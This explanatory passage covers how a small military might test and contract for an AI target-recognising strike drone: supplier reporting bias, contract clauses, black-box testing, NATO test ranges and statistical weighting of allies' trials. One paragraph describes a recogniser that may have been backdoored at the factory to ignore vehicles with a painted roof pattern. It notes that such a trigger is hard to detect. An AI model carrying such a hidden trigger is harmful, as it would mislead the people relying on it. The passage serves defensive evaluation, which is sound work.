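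The measure also leaves out the people whom a faulty drone kills by mistake. Soldiers at the front may prefer an untested drone to none, and their commander can weigh the risk to them of using it against the risk of going without. Farmers near the front have no part in that decision and get less of the benefit. Urgency can therefore justify using the drone early over empty ground, against targets that an operator has picked, but not letting it search for targets where civilians drive. A drone that has not been tested on tractors is no less likely to mistake them for tanks because the need is urgent. Friendly troops need similar protection, since they may drive the same types of vehicle as the enemy.

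The enemy can also learn from early use. Russian specialists have studied captured Bumblebees and praised the quality of their components, according to Ruzic. If one in ten of the small army's drones comes down intact, there is an 88 per cent chance that the enemy will have at least one after 20 launches. Enemy engineers could then run pictures of their own tanks under different camouflage nets through the recogniser until they found a net that defeats it, while the army still had 280 drones in its stores.

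## What evidence can a small military get from suppliers and allies?

The drone's supplier has probably flown it far more often than the small army ever will, and so holds most of the existing test data. The supplier also stands to earn €12 million if the army likes the results, and it can mislead the army without lying by reporting only its best results. Suppose the drone hits its target 75 per cent of the time and the supplier has flown 20 series of ten flights. There is a 69 per cent chance that at least one series had ten hits, and the supplier can truthfully print that series in its brochure.

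Goussac and Boulanin argue that states cannot accept a supplier's assurances about reliability alone, and need either their own experts or trusted outside evaluators to audit the product. They base this mainly on states' legal duties and policy commitments, and do not measure how much better independently tested weapons are.

A military can check suppliers' claims with modest resources. In November 2025 Britain's defence ministry launched the AI Model Arena, a pilot developed with the company Advai that evaluates AI models against the ministry's own benchmarks. The small army could build a crude version with one computer, images it has withheld from bidders, and a script that scores every bidder's recogniser the same way.

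### What to put in the contract

The contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for failures. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish their expectations before bidding starts, including acceptable error rates, documents and test protocols, so that suppliers can design for them. A 2022 Pentagon plan called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies. The small army could start with these terms:

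| Term | What the supplier provides | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results | A log of every launch, including aborted ones, with serial number, software version, conditions and outcome | A brochure that reports only the best series |
| Description of the training data | Places, seasons, vehicle types, cameras and the share of synthetic images | Discovering in December that the images contained no snow |
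| Access to the model | A copy that runs on the army's computer and shows its scores | Having to use a drone for every question |
| Notice of changes | A written warning before any change to the model, camera, processor or software libraries | Flying a version that nobody has tested |
| Withheld tests | The right to test any delivered drone with the army's own images and crews | Tests that the supplier has tuned its product to pass |
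| Payment tied to results | Part of the price stays unpaid until the drone passes | A supplier with nothing to lose |

The supplier can provide the log with almost no extra work if it already keeps one. Serial numbers make it harder for the supplier to leave out failures, because an army that sees records for drones 1 to 60 and 75 to 100 can ask what happened to the other 14.

The army should also choose the test drones itself, at random, because a supplier could leave out the faulty ones. If 30 of the 300 drones have badly aligned cameras, a random sample of 20 has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

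The army could hold back €2.4 million, a fifth of the price, until the drone has flown 20 random missions with no more than two misses. A drone that is 95 per cent reliable would pass 92 per cent of the time, so its maker would expect to lose about €180,000. At 80 per cent reliability, the chance of passing falls to 21 per cent and the expected loss rises to €1.9 million. A supplier that knows its drone is poor would therefore have a good reason not to bid. The clause is useful mainly as a deterrent, because 18 hits in 20 flights show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the drone is at least 72 per cent reliable.

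The contract must also limit retries. If the supplier of the 80 per cent drone may take the test three times without changing the drone, its chance of passing at least once rises to 50 per cent. The army could require a documented repair before each new attempt and charge the supplier for the drones it uses.

A buyer of 300 drones may not get all of this. Goussac and Boulanin note that commercial sensitivities limit how much suppliers disclose, and a company may refuse to hand over training images it regards as its main asset. The army could then accept a written description of the images but insist on the log and the withheld tests, which reveal fewer trade secrets.

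### Testing a sealed product

A foreign supplier may refuse all access to the model, or its government's export rules may forbid access. The army can still control the drone's inputs and record its outputs.

To test a drone with a daylight camera, an engineer can point the camera at a good screen, show the withheld images, and note what the drone marks. At ten seconds each, 3,000 images take a little over eight hours. This is slower than running the model on a computer and reveals less, because the army cannot see whether an unmarked tractor scored just below the threshold. Testing a heat-sensing camera requires real warm objects, since an ordinary screen does not reproduce their heat.

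The army can also run tests that do not involve the recogniser. It can chill the battery, block the satellite signal, or carry the drone on a lorry across the edge of its permitted area to see whether it registers the boundary. A radio receiver can record when the drone transmits and on which frequencies. Engineers can set the drone's clock forward a year and keep it offline for a week to check whether the software stops working when a licence expires or when it cannot reach the supplier.

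To catch undeclared changes, the army can keep one drone from the first delivery and never update it. Engineers then show the same 200 scenes to this drone and to one from each later delivery. If an update has changed the marks on 3 per cent of all scenes, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that the marks will differ on at least one of the 200. Camera noise can also change a mark, so the engineers should first show the scenes to the old drone twice and count how often its marks differ.

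These tests are poor at finding rare hidden behaviour. For example, somebody at the factory could have trained the recogniser to ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern painted on its roof. The army would discover this only if it happened to show the drone that pattern. Access to the model would make the search faster but would not guarantee that the army would find the pattern.

### NATO's test centres and ranges

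An army without a suitable test range may be able to use someone else's. NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) helps companies develop technology with both civilian and military uses. In March 2024 it expanded its network to 182 test centres in 28 countries, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026). The centres include laboratories, simulators and field sites, and companies in the programme can apply for extra money to cover the fees, according to DIANA's *Test Centres*.

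The network is still growing. Romania Insider's *Romania strengthens position in NATO's innovation network* (2026) reports that DIANA's board has included five more Romanian centres in next year's budget. The Finnish research institute VTT is adding test facilities from the company Millog, according to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector. The Dutch institute TNO has also held joint tests with VTT at VTT's drone centre in Oulu.

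DIANA's centres mainly serve manufacturers, though, rather than armies. A company can use all the results to improve its drone but show customers only the favourable ones. The small army should therefore require bidders to hand over every test centre report on the version they are selling. It could also ask one of these institutes to test the drone for it.

NATO's innovation ranges are closer to what the army needs. ASDNews' *New NATO Innovation Range starts counter-drone technology testing in Latvia* (2026) lists five pilot ranges. Estonia's covers cyber security, Italy's covers underwater systems, the Netherlands' covers shallow waters, and Latvia's covers uncrewed systems. Finland and Sweden jointly lead the fifth, which covers communications. Some reports count six, apparently because they treat Finland and Sweden separately.

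*Innovation ranges*, an article by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes most of the early events. The table adds details from ASDNews and from UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter-drone marketplace*.

| Event | What participants tested or showed | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Riihimäki, Finland, December 2025 | Communications, AI decision aids, uncrewed systems, data exchange under electronic attack, Arctic conditions | NATO calls it a technology demonstration |
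| Sēlija, Latvia, 9–13 March 2026 | Interceptor drones, electronic warfare and other counter-drone equipment from 17 companies | NATO's first test campaign at the range |
| Sēlija, late May 2026 | Interceptor drones, including jet-powered ones and one launched from a larger drone | Live demonstrations, timed to coincide with the second test campaign |
| Several sites in Finland, June 2026 | Communications, AI, sensors and links between land and sea systems | Test campaign |

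The Latvian range, Sēlija, could relieve two of the small army's shortages. Tidey (2026) reports in *In Latvia's pine forests, NATO's drone future takes shape* that companies and armed forces can simulate electronic warfare and fly at high altitude there, which other places restrict or forbid. The Latvian government granted the range a special exemption to speed up approvals. In May the Netherlands signed a letter of intent for its forces to use the site regularly, and another small army could seek the same arrangement. But most public accounts of the range concern drones that shoot down other drones, so the army would probably have to bring its own tanks, tractors and netting.

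### Demonstrations and evaluations

A demonstration can show that a system works at least once, while an evaluation can also show that it falls short. That requires someone independent to set the criteria beforehand, count every attempt and report the misses. The May event at Sēlija shows why the difference matters.

The fullest public account of how the systems performed appears to be a journalist's. According to C4ISRNET's *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (2026), an interceptor from the Latvian company Eraser failed on its first attempt, and the target came back unharmed. Eraser later succeeded with a faster version of its drone against a larger target. A buyer cannot combine these two flights into a hit rate, because both the drone and the target had changed. The company's chief executive was also unsure whether the successful drone had flown autonomously or under manual control,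 which an evaluator would need to know before crediting the software with the hit.

The Swedish company Nordic Air Defence made three simulated attacks with its interceptor and succeeded in two. With so few attempts, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the hit rate is at least about 14 per cent. Two German companies flew fast interceptors but did not attempt an interception. A procurement officer could learn little from the event about how often these products work, though the results do not show that they are bad, and the companies deserve some credit for failing in public.

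An earlier test event at Sēlija was closer to an evaluation. Ukrainian operators compared competing systems side by side, and NATO then gave the companies detailed assessments. One company, RDC Systems, told Tidey that NATO's radar had confirmed the speed of its drone, which was "very important for us for marketing purposes". A company with a poor assessment has no such reason to publicise it. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *NATO's Innovation Range for uncrewed systems held in Sēlija* says the March participants "demonstrated and practically tested" their systems, but doesn't make clear whether any of them could fail.

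NATO's communications agency, NCIA, held an event to check whether companies' systems could connect securely and exchange information. It then took the best performers into Baltic Trust 26, a separate exercise in Latvia in August 2026, so a system could clearly fall short. A list of the systems that were not chosen would be as useful to a small army as a list of those selected.

NATO has planned a more formal system for reporting test results, called the Innovation Badge. UK Defence Journal's *The NATO Innovation Badge* explains that a product would receive a score from one to ten for each of several uses, such as guarding a convoy or a border. Observers from other ranges would attend the tests to keep the methods consistent. NATO officials call the badge an assurance level, not a certification, and it applies to one configuration of the product. The company would have to test again after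 a significant change, but in May NATO was still negotiating with its members over what counts as significant. UK Defence Journal's *NATO has a counter-drone problem* points out that a product that earns a badge in September may have changed by December.

NATO expected to award the first badges in September 2026. Its public timeline, updated on 9 November, lists none, but it also omits the launch of a marketplace for counter-drone equipment that month, so it may be incomplete. In any case, a score of eight would be hard to use alone, because the small army would also need to know how many attempts it was based on, how many failed, in what weather and with which software.

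### A year to finish testing

NATO leaders endorsed the badges and ranges in June 2025 as part of the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025). Under the plan, members aim to bring new products into service "in general within 24 months" of identifying a need. They allow about three months for market research and, once they have found potential solutions, a combined 12 months or so for testing and integration.

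These periods are goals, and each member is responsible for its own implementation. NATO members may recognise one another's certification standards but are not required to. The plan accepts more "acquisition and procedural risks" in exchange for speed, which are different from the risk that a weapon strikes the wrong vehicle.

If the small army used all twelve months, it could test the drone in every season. But it also has to fit integration work into that period. If the drone's radio takes until May to work with the army's network, the first snow flights may have to wait until after the deadline. The camera team can film vehicles in snow long before then, so the army should not wait for a working drone to begin.

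NATO's counter-drone marketplace is an early example of how the timetable works in practice. *NATO to cultivate vetted counter-drone vendor pool for nations* (Defense News, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an official expected to choose 18 systems within one to two months and sign contracts by the summer. The marketplace launched on 5 November (NATO, 2026). A delay of a few months is short for military procurement. *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that members can buy 16 products from five companies without a further tender. It also reports a €3.1 million testing fund, about the price of 78 of the small army's drones.

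Ready-made contracts and common tests should save small buyers a lot of work. But UK Defence Journal describes the badge as a way for countries to buy a tested product without a full national evaluation. A small army should use the time it saves to check what the common tests left out.

Countries outside NATO have fewer such arrangements to draw on. Ukrainian companies have tested at Sēlija, firms from Japan, South Korea and Australia have made contact, and officers from Singapore watched the May event. Research institutes in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia have formed an alliance called RTO4DEF, partly to coordinate their test facilities, but all five countries are in NATO. Goussac and Boulanin suggest the American-led AI Partnership for Defense as a place to discuss procurement, though such discussions would not necessarily lead members to exchange test data. They write that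 states are working out how to buy military AI responsibly without learning from one another or sharing a common vocabulary. A small army outside NATO would probably have to approach other buyers of the same drone one by one.

### How much an ally's trials are worth

Suppose an ally has flown the same drone 200 times without a failure, but over flatter ground and with different tactics. To count the flights in full would overstate what they show about the small army's terrain, and to ignore them would waste useful evidence. The army can instead discount them, as it might discount flights with an older version, by giving each one a weight $a$ between 0 and 1:

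$$n_{\text{effective}} = n_{\text{own}} + a\,n_{\text{ally}} \qquad\qquad \text{reliability supported} = 0.05^{1/n_{\text{effective}}}$$

With a weight of one fifth, the ally's 200 flights count as 40. Adding them to the army's own 40 clean flights makes 80, which raises the supported reliability from 92.8 to 96.3 per cent. Bayesian statisticians call this kind of discount a power prior.

| Weight on the ally's 200 clean flights | Effective flights | Reliability supported |
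|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 92.8% |
| 1/20 | 50 | 94.2% |
| 1/5 | 80 | 96.3% |
| 1/2 | 140 | 97.9% |
| 1 | 240 | 98.8% |

No formula can calculate the right weight from the fact that one country has hills and the other does not, so the 95 per cent confidence behind these figures depends on a judgement. The army should publish the weight next to the result. It should also show the result for a weight of zero, so that a sceptical commander can see how much the claim depends on borrowed data.

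Before applying a weight, the army should remove flights that used a different version of the recogniser and any that the supplier has already reported, which it would otherwise count twice. It also has to correct for clustering. If the ally made ten flights a day and same-day results had a correlation of 0.2, the 200 flights give about as much information as 71 independent flights. At a weight of one fifth, they add 14 flights rather than 40, and the supported reliability is 94.6 per cent.

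The army must give the ally's failures the same weight as its successes, or it will be selecting favourable results, as it feared the supplier would. If ten of the 200 flights had failed, the army would add 38 successes and two failures, and the supported reliability would fall to 92.3 per cent, slightly less than the reliability supported by its own flights alone.

The army can give the ally's results a different weight for each part of the drone. A detonator probably works much the same in either country, so the army might count the ally's detonator results almost in full. Battery results carry over only if the temperatures were similar. Recognition is the part most affected by terrain, vehicles and camouflage, so its results should get the lowest weight. To weight each part separately, the army needs the ally's log in enough detail to see how far each flight got and what went wrong.

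### Checking the weight with local flights

The army can use its first few random missions to test whether the ally's results hold in its own terrain. After 200 flights without a failure, the ally can be 95 per cent confident that the drone's failure rate is no more than about 1.5 per cent. If the drone did equally well in the small army's terrain, ten flights there would produce two or more failures less than 1 per cent of the time. Two failures in ten flights would be strong evidence that the ally's record does not apply.

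Ten clean flights are much weaker evidence that it does, because a drone that fails one time in ten would still complete them about a third of the time. The army should therefore let local flights lower the weight, but it should not raise the weight because the first few went well. It could write down a rule like this one, with illustrative weights, before the trials start:

| Result of the first ten local flights | Weight on the ally's flights | Reliability supported if the other 30 local flights succeed |
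|---|---|---|
| No failures | 1/5 | 96.3% |
| One failure | 1/10 | 92.3% |
| Two failures | 0 | 85% |

A finer measurement, such as detection range, can show a difference in fewer flights than a count of hits. Suppose the ally's drones first found the tank at 1,500 metres on average. The small army's ten flights average 1,100 metres, with a standard deviation of 200 metres. The standard error of that average is about 63 metres, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 400 metres. The army should lower the weight it gives the ally's results, even if all ten of its own drones hit their targets.

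The army can check the recogniser without flying by running the ally's images and its own through the same version and comparing the scores. If the recogniser finds 97 per cent of tanks in the ally's images and 85 per cent in the army's, the army should give the ally's flights very little weight when judging how well the recogniser works.

An army is most tempted to borrow an ally's test results when it has used half its own flights to search for faults. If its 20 remaining flights all succeed, they support a reliability of 86 per cent. Adding the ally's flights, counted as 40, would raise that to 95 per cent, but two-thirds of the evidence would then come from another country. A drone that is only 80 per cent reliable in local conditions has a one in nine chance of completing its first ten flights without a failure. An army that stopped testing at that point and added the borrowed 40 flights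 would rate this drone 94 per cent reliable.

### What the army has to find out for itself

The ally's operators may have had more training, better screens or more time to decide. Even if they rejected 90 per cent of the recogniser's mistakes, the small army would not know how many its own soldiers would reject at the end of a night shift. It can repeat the ally's test by showing its own operators the same recorded flights.

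An ally also can't provide evidence about local terrain, including details that nobody would think to put in a trial report. Farmers in the small army's country may use a tractor that the ally has never seen, or cover their hay with green tarpaulins about the size of a lorry. The army can film these cheaply, and the footage would also be its most useful contribution to a shared collection.

Rules of engagement, the orders that state when soldiers may use force, can change what a trial measures. If an ally lets a drone finish its attack after the radio link fails, but the small army requires the drone to break off, some of the hits in the ally's trial would be attacks that the small army forbids. The ally would also have no evidence on whether the drone breaks off properly, because it didn't test that.

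The country that fields a system also remains legally responsible for it, so an ally's trial data can support that country's Article 36 review but not replace it. If a drone kills a civilian, the government that fielded it will not be able to cite another country's test certificate as proof that it took enough care. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that contracts require suppliers to share the documents needed for a legal review and to flag later changes that call for another assessment.

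### Secrecy and dependence

An ally may refuse to share its test failures, because an enemy who learned the conditions in which the drone misses would know how to hide. It may say only that the drone "passed", and the small army cannot judge how far to rely on that without knowing how many flights there were or what counted as a pass. A useful minimum would be the number of successes and failures in each broad condition, the test dates, and the recogniser's file fingerprint.

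If even that is too sensitive, each army could run the other's test images through its own copy of the recogniser and return only the totals. They could also send observers to each other's trials, as NATO plans to do between its ranges. Each new copy of the withheld images makes a leak to the supplier more likely, so the small army should lend only some of them.

Allies, like suppliers, can have an interest in favorable test results. A government whose factories build the drone may want to export it, and an army that has already bought it may not want to admit a mistake. Sharing evidence also spreads its errors. If five armies rely on the same 200 test flights, and every tank in those flights stood in the open, all five may discover only in combat that the drone misses tanks hidden in tree lines.

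*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an opinion piece published by the British trade association techUK (2026), argues that a buyer who cannot work out how a system fails depends on the vendor. Its example is the February 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, when the US military faced losing access to a system that it used across its operations and could not adequately replace. The example supports the warning about dependence better than the argument for testing, because the Pentagon could have learned more about the system's behaviour from independent tests, but the tests would not have kept it running.

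The small army could reduce its dependence by buying 150 drones from each of two suppliers, but it would then have to divide its 40 flights between them and would learn less about each. It would also need two sets of spares and two training courses. For a purchase this small, one supplier is probably better value, provided the contract lets the army keep flying the last approved version without the supplier's permission or servers. The army should also test whether the drones can fly without the supplier, by cutting a few off from it for a month and then launching them.
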